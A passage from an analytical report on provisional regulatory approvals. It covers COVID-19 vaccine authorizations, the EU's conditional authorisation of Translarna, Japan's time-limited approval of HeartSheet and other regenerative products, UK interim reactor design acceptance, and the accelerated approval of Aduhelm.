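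The FDA had anticipated this. In its October 2020 guidance, it said that an authorization was not in itself a reason to end blinded follow-up, and it asked companies to explain how they would deal with participants who left. In practice, Pfizer and Moderna, the maker of a similar vaccine, offered their vaccines to the placebo groups in the months after authorization and continued to follow all participants.

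Some statisticians had proposed a cleverer solution, a blinded crossover. Everyone returns for a second round of injections and gets whichever of the vaccine or placebo they didn't get the first time, and nobody is told the order. All participants end up vaccinated, and researchers can still compare early and late vaccination fairly. Neither Pfizer nor Moderna adopted it, since it meant extra visits and injections for tens of thousands of people who could increasingly get a vaccine elsewhere. Novavax, whose American trial started later, did use it.

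Pfizer's trial provided some evidence about lasting protection before it lost its placebo group. Efficacy fell from about 96% in the first two months after the second dose to about 84% after four months. In Moderna's trial, researchers later found fewer infections among people who had switched from placebo to the vaccine than among those vaccinated at the start, which also suggested that protection faded. But a crossover could not replace a permanent placebo group for detecting delayed harm.

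The damage was limited because the trial had produced its main result before authorization. If the FDA had authorized the vaccine in the summer of 2020 on antibody levels alone, many participants would have left before researchers could count enough infections. The FDA limited the scope of its hydroxychloroquine authorization to avoid that problem by steering patients into trials where possible. A regulator that plans to rely on a confirmatory study therefore has good reason to make sure the study has enrolled enough people before granting permission.

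### The Janssen vaccine and a rare clot

The FDA authorized a third vaccine, from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen, on 27 February 2021. It could be stored in an ordinary refrigerator and needed only one dose, which made it useful for people who were hard to reach twice.

On 13 April the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of the vaccine. They had received reports of six women aged 18 to 48 with blood clots in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. One woman had died. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses by then, so there was less than one reported case per million doses.

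An ordinary trial would have been too small to measure a risk that low. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in Janssen's main trial, and even if none of them had suffered a particular injury, the true rate of that injury could still have been about one in 7,000.

Six reports were enough to cause alarm because clots and low platelets rarely occur together. European regulators had also just linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. The heart problems reported after patients took hydroxychloroquine were much harder to interpret, because COVID-19 or other drugs could have caused them.

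The agencies used the pause to look for more cases and to warn doctors against heparin, a standard treatment for clots that could make this condition worse. They found 15 cases, all in women, and on 23 April they lifted the pause and added a warning to the vaccine's information sheets. The risk was about seven per million among women under 50. The agencies judged that the vaccine still prevented far more deaths than it caused among adults as a whole.

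Some critics thought the pause had frightened people away from vaccination over a tiny risk. The strength of that objection depends on whether people had a practical alternative to Janssen's single-dose vaccine. A 30-year-old woman who could get the Pfizer vaccine the same week lost little by avoiding Janssen's, but a homeless man who would not return for a second dose might have lost a lot.

The FDA took account of that difference in May 2022, more than a year after the pause, although other vaccines had been plentiful for most of that time. After confirming 60 cases and nine deaths, it limited the Janssen vaccine to adults who could not have another vaccine or would otherwise refuse vaccination. The FDA revoked the authorization in June 2023 at Janssen's request.

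### What made withdrawal fast

Reporting duties helped reveal the problem with the Janssen vaccine. The vaccine's authorization required the company and vaccination providers to report serious adverse events, and officials could compare the reports with a fairly accurate count of doses. Hydroxychloroquine's authorization also required reporting, but the decisive evidence on that drug came from a British trial that the FDA had not ordered.

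The FDA's power to revoke authorizations mattered more. When the evidence on hydroxychloroquine changed, the FDA needed only to find that the drug no longer met the criteria to revoke its authorization immediately. U.S. law also lets patients who are already taking a revoked product continue if their doctor thinks it necessary.

Hydroxychloroquine was an easy case in one respect, though, because no company was fighting to protect its sales. The applicant was BARDA, the government agency that develops emergency medical products, and it requested the revocation itself. The antibody tests are better evidence that the FDA can revoke a seller's authorization. In June 2020 the FDA revoked the authorization of a test made by the company Chembio after government scientists found that it performed poorly.

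### Political pressure

Law360's *Malaria Meds Don't Cure Virus, May Hinder Gilead Drug* (2020) reports that President Trump had called hydroxychloroquine a "game changer" without evidence. Rick Bright, who led BARDA when it requested the authorization, later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had pushed for wide access to the drug, and that he had supported an authorization limited to hospitals as the less dangerous option.

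The FDA memo defends the decision as reasonable on the evidence available in March. It adds that doctors were already using the drugs widely, which threatened supplies for patients with other diseases and for clinical trials. Supply was a real problem, but is irrelevant to whether a drug "may be effective". The thin evidence and the overlooked flaw in the dosing argument make the charge of pressure plausible, though they don't prove it.

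The charge of political pressure is weaker for the Pfizer vaccine. Trump wanted a vaccine before the election of 3 November 2020. The FDA's guidance asked for two months of follow-up, which made that date practically impossible, and the White House held the guidance up. The FDA published the requirement anyway. On 11 December the *Washington Post* reported that the White House chief of staff had told Commissioner Stephen Hahn to authorize the vaccine that day or resign. Hahn said this account was untrue and that the White House had only encouraged the agency to keep working quickly. The FDA's outside advisers had voted 17 to 4 in favour of authorization the day before, so any pressure probably changed the timing by only hours.

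A publicly stated evidence requirement gave the FDA a specific standard to defend against the White House, whereas for hydroxychloroquine it had only the statute's vague wording.

### The end of the vaccine authorizations in 2025

Some COVID-19 vaccines stayed under emergency authorization for years, especially for children. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine for children under five in June 2022 and still had not fully approved it for them three years later.

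On 27 August 2025 the FDA revoked the remaining emergency use authorizations for COVID-19 vaccines. The same day it approved updated vaccines from Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with a condition that raised their risk. Pfizer's approval started at age five, so the FDA no longer authorized that vaccine for younger children. Moderna's covered high-risk children from six months. Doctors could still prescribe an approved vaccine to a healthy adult under 65, but the FDA had not approved that use.

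That spring, FDA leaders had argued that the benefit of repeated doses for healthy younger people was uncertain and that companies should test it in new placebo-controlled trials. Medical societies objected that the narrower approvals would make doses harder to get for people who wanted protection and for healthy infants, who are at higher risk than older children.

The federal public health emergency for COVID-19 ended in May 2023. The authorizations lasted another 27 months because they depended on a separate declaration under section 564, and such declarations have not needed yearly renewal since 2013.

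## Approvals that lapse unless renewed in Europe and Japan, 2006 to 2026

The American vaccine authorizations lasted as long as they did partly because nobody had to renew them. In the European Union and Japan, provisional approvals expire on a set date unless renewed. On paper, this is much stricter than accelerated approval in the United States, which continues until the FDA acts to end it. In practice, both the European Union and Japan let companies keep selling while officials considered their cases, and one medicine stayed on sale in Europe for more than ten years without passing a confirmatory study.

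### Europe's one-year term

The EU's conditional marketing authorisation covers medicines for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases, for rare diseases and for public health emergencies. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) sets four tests for granting one:

- the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far;
- the company will probably be able to supply the missing clinical data;
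- no satisfactory treatment exists, or the new one is a major advance;
- the benefit to public health of having the medicine now outweighs the risk of acting on incomplete data.

The second test excludes medicines that nobody could ever study fully, for which the EU has a separate kind of authorisation. Except in emergencies, only the clinical evidence may be incomplete, so the company must already have finished its laboratory and manufacturing work. The company must also state in the package leaflet that the authorisation is conditional, a word the FDA declined to use in 1992.

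The authorisation lasts one year. At least six months before it ends, the company must apply for renewal and report on its unfinished studies. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) then has 90 days to advise whether the benefits still outweigh the risks, and it can change the studies or their deadlines. The European Commission makes the decision. If the company applied on time, the authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides, because the regulation's drafters wanted medicines to leave the market only for reasons of public health, not because of administrative delay. An authorisation therefore expires by default only when the company fails to apply.

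The yearly cycle is also too short for clinical trials. A company's first renewal application is due about six months after approval, but a confirmatory trial takes years, so the committee has no trial results to consider at most reviews. The reviews do give it a regular occasion to check on progress, which the Environmental Protection Agency never had with its conditional pesticides.

### Translarna, 2014 to 2025

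Translarna, made by PTC Therapeutics, is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that gradually destroys the muscles and eventually kills. Some patients have a mutation that makes their cells stop too early when building dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Translarna is meant to help cells read past the mutation. The European Commission authorised it on 31 July 2014 for patients who could still walk.

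The first confirmatory study failed, though it suggested that patients whose walking was already getting worse might respond better. At the 2016 renewal the committee kept Translarna on the market and told PTC to run a second study, mainly in those patients. Genentech had earlier asked the FDA to let it keep an approval for Avastin while it ran another study, and Covis later asked the same for Makena, but the FDA refused both requests.

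The second study randomly assigned 360 patients to Translarna or a placebo for 72 weeks. EMA reported that among the 185 in the target group, the distance they could walk in six minutes fell by 82 metres on Translarna and 90 metres on placebo. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

PTC had some evidence in its favour, because the gap across all the patients was 14 metres, which would have been statistically significant if it had been the main analysis. But this implies that Translarna did more for the patients who were expected to benefit less, the opposite of what the study set out to confirm. The committee also noted that the drug had only a very small effect on dystrophin in further laboratory work, according to EMA's October 2024 announcement, *Translarna*.

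The committee recommended against renewal on 14 September 2023. PTC requested a re-examination, and the committee reached the same view in January 2024. In May the Commission asked it to reconsider, and to assess whether data from ordinary care might change its recommendation. A judgment of the EU's Court of Justice had meanwhile led EMA to convene a new group of neurology advisers, so the assessment returned to the stage of consulting advisers. The committee recommended against renewal again in June and, after PTC requested another re-examination, for the fourth time in October.

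These extra rounds added little evidence. EMA explained that, of three publications the Commission wanted considered, one pooled trials the committee had already assessed, one measured how much twelve clinicians agreed on using the drug, and one described a new patient registry. PTC's best evidence was a comparison of two older registries, in which some treated patients kept walking for longer. Doctors followed the treated patients from 2015 to 2022 and the untreated ones from 2006 to 2016, so better general care could explain some of the difference. The committee gave more weight to the two randomised studies.

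The Commission finally ended the authorisation on 28 March 2025, but PTC Therapeutics told families in its *Update to the Duchenne Community* (2025) that individual EU countries might still allow access. The drug also remained approved for use in Britain's National Health Service, according to Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna (ataluren)*.

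### Japan's longer term and harder test

Japan's scheme began in 2014 and covers regenerative medicines, including gene therapies and treatments made from living cells. The health ministry (MHLW) can approve a product for up to seven years if it is biologically variable, the evidence indicates that it is likely to work, and its harms are not so great that they make it worthless. Before the term ends, the company must apply again and show that the product does work. This is a harder test than Europe's annual renewal because the company must get full approval or lose its right to sell the product.

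The entry standard is lower than it may sound. MHLW's *Guidance for Conditional and Time-Limited Approval for Regenerative Medical Products* (2024) calculates its example trial sizes using a 10% significance level instead of the usual 5%. Companies can also use a biological marker as evidence, or a comparison with how untreated patients usually fare.

The ministry defends this on practical grounds. Living cells vary, so a convincing trial needs many patients, and rare diseases have too few. Makers may only produce small quantities. Some patients would die during a long development programme. The ministry therefore treats the provisional period as one stage of clinical development, and under its guidance the approval expires if the company cannot confirm that the product works.

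### HeartSheet

HeartSheet, made by Terumo, was a treatment for severe heart failure caused by blocked arteries. Doctors took muscle from the patient's thigh, the company grew cells from it, and surgeons opened the chest and laid five sheets of those cells on the heart. Terumo had tested it in seven patients, with no comparison group. Because heart failure varies a good deal over time and patients in a trial get close attention, the trial provided very little evidence about whether the sheets helped.

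The ministry approved HeartSheet in September 2015 for five years. Terumo (2015) announced that full approval would require results from 60 patients. Contracts with hospitals took longer than expected, and in January 2019 the ministry extended the term to eight years, longer than the law allows for an initial approval.

MHLW's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) gives the results. Surgeons had transplanted sheets into 49 of the first 60 patients. In nine others the cells had not grown well enough to use, one patient had died before the operation, and one had dropped out. Terumo compared the 49 with 102 similar patients who had not received HeartSheet. The comparison was not randomized, and the untreated patients were on average ten years older.

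In the raw figures, 20% of the HeartSheet patients died, compared with 28% of the others. Statisticians then adjusted for age, kidney function and other characteristics, which reversed the comparison, to 26% and 22%. On the main measure, death related to heart disease, the adjusted risk was 1.9 times as high with HeartSheet, though the uncertainty range was 0.8 to 4.4.

Terumo argued that other measures favoured its product. The share of HeartSheet patients with severe symptoms had fallen from 98% to 26% within a year, compared with 93% to 65% among the other patients. But the doctors who graded the symptoms knew which patients had had the operation. An outside laboratory measured how well the hearts were pumping and found that HeartSheet patients had improved no more than the others.

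Terumo had sized the study on the assumption that the sheets would cut two-year cardiac deaths from 25% to 5%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. On 24 July 2024 the ministry's advisory council still supported refusing full approval. The reviewers added that they couldn't accept the risks of chest surgery under general anaesthetic for a treatment with no demonstrated benefit. Two days later Pharma Japan's *HeartSheet’s Conditional Approval to Be Withdrawn as Early as August* (2024) reported that the ministry was expected to withdraw the existing approval within weeks.

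### Collategene

Collategene, a gene therapy for severely blocked arteries in the limbs, left the market before regulators decided whether to grant it full approval. The ministry gave the biotechnology company AnGes provisional approval in March 2019. As with HeartSheet, the company had to follow every patient treated, according to the *Review Report* (2018) of the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which reviews applications for the ministry. AnGes applied for full approval in 2023. In June 2024 it withdrew the application and stopped sales, intending to apply again later, according to Citeline's *AnGes To Withdraw, Refile HGF Gene Therapy In Japan*. PMDA's public product list now shows the authorisation as expired.

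HeartSheet and Collategene were two of the first four products approved under the scheme. PMDA lists the other two, Stemirac and Delytact, only as conditionally approved.

### The stem cell approvals of 2026

On 6 March 2026 the ministry provisionally approved two products made from induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, which are adult cells reprogrammed so that they can turn into many other cell types. They were the first iPS cell products approved anywhere, according to Jiji Press' *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell-Based Products* (2026).

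One of them, Cuorips's RiHEART, treats the same kind of heart failure as HeartSheet and also requires chest surgery. Its sheets contain heart muscle cells grown from a donor's cells, so production doesn't depend on whether a sick patient's own cells will grow, but patients need three immune-suppressing drugs for 90 days. MHLW's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2026) records that PMDA's reviewers expected "some efficacy" but noted that the available information was limited. The approval lasts the full seven years.

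The other, Amchepry from Sumitomo Pharma, supplies dopamine-producing nerve cells to people with Parkinson's disease. In an early study, several patients moved better and their brains made more dopamine, according to The Medicine Maker's *Japan Clears First iPSC Therapies for Clinical Use*.

In its 2024 guidance, the ministry tells companies to consider random assignment, blinded assessment and control groups when planning follow-up studies. These features would have made HeartSheet's results easier to interpret. Yet the published conditions for RiHEART do not require a randomised comparison, and the example given is surveillance of every treated patient. If Cuorips follows Terumo's design, the reviewers could be having much the same argument about RiHEART in 2033.

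### Who pays during the trial period

The sponsor of an ordinary trial usually supplies the treatment, but Japan's public health insurance pays for provisionally approved products, so the public in effect funded HeartSheet's confirmatory study. Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) used HeartSheet as a case study of the scheme's weaknesses in *Japan's Conditional/Time-Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*. They warned in the abstract that the scheme "risks endorsing costly, unclear treatments under national health care".

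Insurers had similar complaints. In July 2024, Pharma Japan reported that one had criticized AnGes for changing course on Collategene. A month later Chuikyo, the council that advises the ministry on insurance coverage and prices, called for rethinking coverage of provisionally approved products. According to headlines collected in Pharma Japan's *Japan Panel Says No to Full Approval of HeartSheet*, Chuikyo backed halving the profit element in the prices of these products in November 2025, and new pricing rules followed in January 2026, starting with Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

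A lower price during the provisional period is a good idea even apart from the savings. If the price rises only after the product passes its tests, the company has a reason to finish them quickly even though it is already selling the product.

### Health apps in Germany

Germany has applied the same design to health apps. Since 2020 its medical device regulator, BfArM, has been able to list an app provisionally for up to a year, during which doctors can prescribe it and public insurers pay for it. The maker must show in that time that the app helps patients. BfArM can extend the period by up to a year, and it removes apps whose makers fail to supply the evidence.

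An app can change much more easily than a drug. If the maker updates it during the study, the results may apply to a version that patients no longer use. Makers therefore have to notify BfArM of significant changes, but it is hard to tell which changes are significant.

### Whether the end date shortened the lag

The fairest comparison with the American withdrawals counts time from when officials first formally opposed the product. For HeartSheet, that was in a PMDA review of 19 March 2024. The table uses August 2024, when HeartSheet's approval was expected to end, as its end date. For Collategene, the total runs to the end of sales.

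| | First official move against it, to end of approval | Total time approved |
|---|---|---|
| Avastin for breast cancer (US) | 11 months | 45 months |
| Makena (US) | 30 months | 146 months |
| Translarna (EU) | 18 months | 128 months |
| HeartSheet (Japan) | about 5 months | about 107 months |
| Collategene (Japan) | no official move | about 63 months |

Europe's end date made little difference to Translarna. PTC applied for renewal, so the authorisation continued through four negative opinions, and the dispute took about as long as an American one. The authorisation lasted more than eight years after the first failed study, which the committee had received by 2016. The committee did examine that failure and order another study, so renewal was not entirely automatic, but it chose the option that kept the drug on sale.

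Japan's last stage was much quicker. Terumo needed a new approval for HeartSheet, and once the ministry had decided to refuse it, the company had little left to defend. Terumo also had little money at stake, with only 56 recorded transplants in about seven years. HeartSheet therefore doesn't show how the scheme would work when a company is protecting a billion-dollar product.

The ministry extended HeartSheet's deadline from five years to eight when the study ran late. Terumo applied for full approval on 7 September 2023, less than two weeks before the eight years were up, and HeartSheet kept its provisional approval for roughly another ten months while officials reviewed the application.

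The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how confident the ministry needed to be that HeartSheet worked to justify provisional approval. If patients would have waited the same eight years for the evidence without provisional approval, the required probability was about 53%. If a company unable to sell its product would have finished a proper trial in four years, it rises to about 69%, which is hard to justify from a trial with seven patients.

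## Interim design acceptance for reactors in the United Kingdom, 2007 to 2026

In December 2011, British regulators granted interim acceptance to two nuclear reactor designs and listed a total of 82 unresolved issues with them. Unlike the approval of HeartSheet, which surgeons put into patients while its maker was still gathering evidence that it worked, interim acceptance does not let anyone use the technology. The regulators did not intend to let anyone start building the nuclear part of either plant until its designers had settled every issue on their list.

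### Reviewing a design before it has a site

Generic design assessment (GDA) is a review of a reactor design before anyone has permission to build it at a particular site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which until April 2011 was a directorate of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reviews safety and security. The Environment Agency reviews radioactive waste and other effects on the environment. If the design satisfies both regulators, ONR issues a design acceptance confirmation and the Environment Agency issues a statement of design acceptability.

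The process grew out of a government energy review in 2006. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) explains that designers can change a plant more easily on paper than after construction has begun. Several power stations can also share one review. The process is voluntary, and a company can apply for a site licence without it. Designers who choose it pay the regulators' costs.

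In the first round, the regulators examined the designers' safety claims, then the arguments for those claims, and then the evidence. A full safety case is too large to check line by line, so they checked samples chosen to expose weaknesses. Four designs entered in 2007 and two dropped out, leaving the EPR, from the French companies EDF and AREVA, and the AP1000, from the American company Westinghouse.

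The Health and Safety Executive and Environment Agency's *Guidance on the Management of GDA Outcomes* (2010) set out three possible outcomes for an assessment. The regulators could accept the design, refuse to accept it if they found a serious shortfall, or grant interim acceptance if they were "largely content" and thought the designer could solve every significant problem that remained. They called these remaining problems GDA issues. For each one, the designer had to submit a resolution plan describing the necessary work and how long it would take.

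Designers had to settle the GDA issues before the regulators would consider letting anyone build the "nuclear island", which includes the reactor building and supporting buildings such as diesel generator buildings, but not sea defences or distant pump houses. Lesser gaps, called assessment findings, could wait until a later stage of the project. For example, a designer had to show before construction that the main buildings could survive earthquakes and high winds, but could leave the exact criteria for testing mechanical equipment until later.

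### The lists of December 2011

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued both interim acceptances on 14 December 2011, each valid for ten years. ONR's *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR™ Reactor* (2011) lists 31 issues, and its *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the AP1000® Reactor* (2011) lists 51. Both companies still had to respond to the lessons of the Fukushima accident of March 2011.

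Kevin Allars, who ran ONR's programme for new reactors, warned against ranking the designs by their number of issues because the issues differed in size, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Westinghouse pauses at end of UK reactor generic design approval process*. The counts therefore do not show that the EPR was the safer or more complete design. One of Westinghouse's issues was converting mechanical equipment and steelwork connections to metric units. Another was whether a new type of steel and concrete wall was strong enough for the building that shields the reactor.

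### The EPR's control systems

The most prominent dispute over the EPR began more than two years before interim acceptance. A reactor has control systems for normal running and safety systems that take over when something goes wrong. The British, French and Finnish regulators' *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (HSE, ASN and STUK, 2009) explains that a safety system which protects against the failure of a control system must not fail along with it. The EPR had too many connections between its control and safety systems for the regulators to be confident of that.

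British regulators had set out their objections in the Health and Safety Executive's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (April 2009). The EPR relied on a main computer system and a backup for protection, both originally developed by the same company. Less important systems could send instructions to the most important one, whereas British practice usually allowed information to flow only the other way. The control room had no manual controls or displays built to the highest safety class.

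EDF and AREVA claimed that the main system would fail once in every 100,000 times the plant needed it, and the backup once in every 10,000. Multiplying these figures implies that both would fail once in a billion times, but this is valid only if the two systems fail independently. If just 1% of the main system's failures also disabled the backup, both would fail once in ten million times, a hundred times as often as claimed.

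HSE thought the companies would find their figures very difficult, if not impossible, to justify. Nuclear standards normally limited such claims to one failure in 10,000 for a single computer system. For the most frequent faults at Sizewell B, an existing British reactor, the operator had claimed only one joint failure in ten million, and its second system did not use computers. The EPR's designers could not simply claim less reliability, because their own analysis suggested that the plant's estimated risk would then approach or exceed the regulator's limits. HSE suggested a backup made of simpler hardware, like the one on the EPR being built in Finland.

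The companies agreed to most of what HSE wanted. According to World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*, they made communication one-way, added controls and displays of a high safety class, lowered their reliability claims and promised a safety system that did not use computers. HSE then downgraded its objection, which no longer threatened acceptance of the design.

However, the companies had not given the regulators a detailed design for the new system, so the missing design became one of the 31 GDA issues. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required* required a document explaining which standards the system would meet, why it was fit for purpose, and what evidence would support each claim.

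EDF and AREVA responded with their *Resolution Plan for GI-UKEPR-CI-01* (2011), which divided the work into six tasks. They had already invited bids for the system, and would first choose a supplier and a technology sufficiently different from the computer systems. Then they would write an initial safety case for the system and update the reactor's other safety documents to match. They planned to leave the detailed design until site licensing, and to say when any missing evidence would arrive.

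*GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2013) reports that ONR's assessor found the result sufficient to close the issue. The changes also helped the companies with a separate issue about having more than one way to protect the reactor against frequent faults. But the assessor noted that a lack of detailed information had limited the review. ONR had therefore closed the issue based on a good argument about a system that nobody had yet designed in detail, and the assessor passed the remaining questions on as assessment findings.

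### One year for the EPR, more than five for the AP1000

EDF and AREVA meant to settle all their issues by the end of 2012. Their answers to ONR ran up to about four months late, according to I-Nuclear's *EDF, Areva overhaul UK EPR design review efforts to meet end-year deadline* (2012), and they revised their plans to make up the time. In December the regulators confirmed that they had closed twelve issues together, leaving only one (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Twelve more issues closed on UK EPR reactor design*, 2012). The remaining issue was the final, consistent set of design and safety documents, and assessors agreed to close it on 7 December. The EPR received full acceptance later that month.

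If regulators closed many issues just before a deadline, they may have lowered their standards to meet it. Or the answers may have arrived late, with many depending on the same final documents. The published dates fit both explanations.

Westinghouse asked to pause the assessment of its AP1000 reactor as soon as it had interim acceptance. The company would not work on the remaining issues until it had secured funding, according to World Nuclear News' *Update issued on UK GDA progress*. By July 2011 the regulators considered 46 of its 51 plans for resolving the issues credible, so they had no obvious technical reason to expect a long delay. The assessment was finished in 2017.

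The companies' commercial prospects probably explain more of this difference than the number of issues does. EDF planned to build a power station at Hinkley Point in Somerset, where preparatory work was beginning in December 2011, but it could not build the reactors until the EPR passed. A ban on construction gives a company a strong reason to produce evidence only if the company expects to build.

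### Acceptance without permission to build

Interim acceptance gave investors information, but it did not permit construction of the plant or expose the public to any risk from it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2011) wrote that the EPR's interim acceptance "does not in itself permit any additional action" in building a power station. Even full acceptance had no legal force, and a company still needed a site licence and then ONR's consent before it could start work on the nuclear island.

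Investors still benefited from knowing what work remained and that regulators had found no flaw they considered fatal. The regulators also promised not to reassess the parts they had accepted unless the design changed.

Interim design acceptance was therefore not provisional approval as defined for drugs and pesticides. In the earlier comparison of permission and refusal, *X* is the time a bad product stays in use, which is zero here. But *W*, the time people wait for a good product, hardly gets shorter. A safe reactor supplies electricity sooner only if companies use the interim period to plan and raise money, and in the meantime the country has to get its power elsewhere.

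ONR also needed no way to withdraw the reactors from use, because Westinghouse had nothing on sale in Britain that depended on its interim acceptance. When Westinghouse stopped work, ONR did not have to prove that the AP1000 was dangerous or fight the company at a hearing. By contrast, a pesticide maker that fails to deliver a study can go on selling its product, and the American plants of the early 1970s operated under interim cooling criteria while regulators were still arguing about whether those criteria were good enough.

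The EPR also provides some evidence for Justice Douglas's warning about money already spent on a reactor. Regulators in the United Kingdom, Finland and France objected to its control systems at about the same time. World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* reports that redesign was harder in Finland and France, where construction was well advanced. The Finnish and French regulators still demanded changes, though, and the Finnish plant already had the kind of hardware backup that HSE wanted.

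### Cost, delay and pressure to finish

The EPR's assessment took about five and a half years. World Nuclear News reported that by June 2011 the process had cost both applicants about £24.5 million in regulatory charges, and ONR acknowledges that a designer's own costs are much higher than what ONR charges. Full acceptance does not guarantee a site licence or permission to build, so a company can pay all these costs without getting to build a power station.

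ONR replies that the pace depends largely on the designer. Its 2024 guidance describes poor or late documents as the largest risk to completing an assessment, and the late answers on the EPR support this. The guidance also lists a shortage of ONR staff as a possible cause of delay. In 2019 the regulators revised their guidance to make the process more efficient and flexible while keeping its standards, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *New GDA guidance for requesting parties* (2019).

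Critics can also make the opposite complaint, that regulators moved too fast. The regulators had planned to finish in mid-2011, mainly because of the government's energy security aims. World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* (2011) reported that about halfway through, it became clear that some technical problems would have to wait. Interim acceptance let everyone announce a result that year. Westinghouse's design received it with a list of 51 unresolved issues, and Westinghouse (2011) called it "a tremendous milestone" the same day.

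The deadline did less harm than it could have because the regulators published the unresolved issues and kept the ban on nuclear construction. It changed what they could announce but did not allow anyone to build sooner.

### Small reactors and the later guidance

The interim category still exists, but ONR now expects to use it rarely. Its 2024 guidance says that a separate period for resolving GDA issues should be necessary only "by exception". It also warns that the design and the relevant standards may both have changed after a long pause, so the regulators may have to repeat some of their work. The AP1000, which was paused for several years, faced this risk.

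Assessments now have three steps, which should take about four years in total. First, the designer and ONR agree what the review will cover and identify gaps. ONR then looks for fundamental problems that could rule the design out, and finally examines the design in detail. ONR can delay the next step if the designer's work isn't ready, so an unresolved problem is more likely to hold up the review than to end in interim acceptance. Smaller questions can still become assessment findings for the company that builds the plant.

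A designer can also stop after the second step and receive a "GDA statement", which gives ONR's view so far and lists the areas that need more work. This option suits companies that want an early opinion on an unfinished design. The statement carries less weight than interim acceptance because ONR has not yet done its detailed review.

Rolls-Royce SMR's small reactor went on to the third step after ONR reported no significant issue that might prevent its acceptance, according to NS Energy's *UK SMR Competition*. A state-owned company has since hired Rolls-Royce SMR to design the first plant, at Wylfa in Wales. Business News Wales' *Landmark Agreement Secures Next Step for Small Modular Reactors at Wylfa* reports that the government had allocated £2.6 billion for the contract and the wider programme, but the final investment decision was still to come.

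Other designs are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 TerraPower announced that its Natrium reactor had entered the process (TerraPower, *CEO Statement*, 2026). Natrium is a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium, as was Fermi 1, which partly melted near Detroit in 1966. In September the government told regulators to start assessing the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor from the American company X-energy (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment*, 2026).

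Less than three months later, on 3 December, the government endorsed a plan for up to twelve Xe-100 reactors at Hartlepool in north-east England (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Next generation nuclear project endorsed*, 2026). The first step of a design assessment normally takes a year. The endorsement was only in principle, but it opened talks about financing, according to Patel (*X-energy and Centrica Secure First UK Advanced Nuclear Pipeline Endorsement*, 2026).

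Governments can therefore still commit to a reactor before its safety review is finished, as happened in 1956, when the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission announced plans to attend the Fermi 1 groundbreaking before his agency had approved the reactor. The British system offers more protection because ONR is independent of the department promoting the project. Ministers can ask ONR to assess a design, but only the regulators decide whether to continue an assessment, and no one can start building the nuclear part of the Hartlepool plant without ONR's permission.

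## Aduhelm, the 2022 reform and the record of accelerated approval, 2021 to 2026

The biggest dispute about accelerated approval, the pathway the FDA had used for Avastin and Makena, came in 2021 over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. Congress responded in December 2022 by giving the FDA stronger powers over companies that had not yet delivered their evidence.

### Approval on amyloid

Biogen's Aduhelm is an antibody that clears amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. According to the leading theory, plaque sets off inflammation that damages neurons, so clearing it should slow the loss of memory and thinking. Biogen tested this in two large trials of the same design and stopped both early when an interim analysis suggested they would fail. In the fuller data, patients on a high dose in one trial had declined slightly more slowly than those on placebo, but the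 other trial showed no benefit.

In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers firmly rejected this as proof that the drug worked, according to RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval*. On 7 June 2021 the FDA instead granted Aduhelm accelerated approval because the drug reduced plaque, which the agency considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It gave Biogen nine years to complete a confirmatory trial, according to Wallach, Ramachandran and colleagues' *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* (2021). Three of the advisers resigned.

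Biogen had already measured memory and thinking in two trials, so it did not need a surrogate to save time. The trials' results conflicted even though Aduhelm had cleared plaque in both, which made plaque look like a worse guide to patients' health. Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated and raised the possibility that the FDA had used the accelerated approval pathway to get around evidence too weak for full approval.

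The FDA did have some basis for relying on plaque, though. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) looked at large trials of eight plaque-clearing antibodies in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a paper for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses whether drugs are worth their prices. They credit only two, lecanemab and donanemab, with any sign of slowing decline, so they evidently don't count Aduhelm's one favourable trial. The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in July 2023. Clearing plaque can probably help, then, but two out of eight is a poor record for a surrogate, and lecanemab's success doesn't show that Aduhelm worked.

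### Medicare as a second gate

Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for Aduhelm. Most people with Alzheimer's in the United States are old enough for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, and few could afford the drug without it. Medicare normally pays for drugs the FDA has approved. But because the link between plaque and patients' health was so uncertain, the agency that runs Medicare decided to pay for Aduhelm and other antibodies of its type only for patients who took part in a study that collected more data. This policy is called "coverage with evidence development".

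Aduhelm therefore had to pass two tests. The FDA had asked whether less plaque was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and Medicare asked whether the evidence justified paying for the drug outside research. Medicare couldn't ban Aduhelm, but its decision worked much like a scope limit. It also gave patients a reason to join studies, whereas ordinary coverage would have let them get the drug without risking a placebo.

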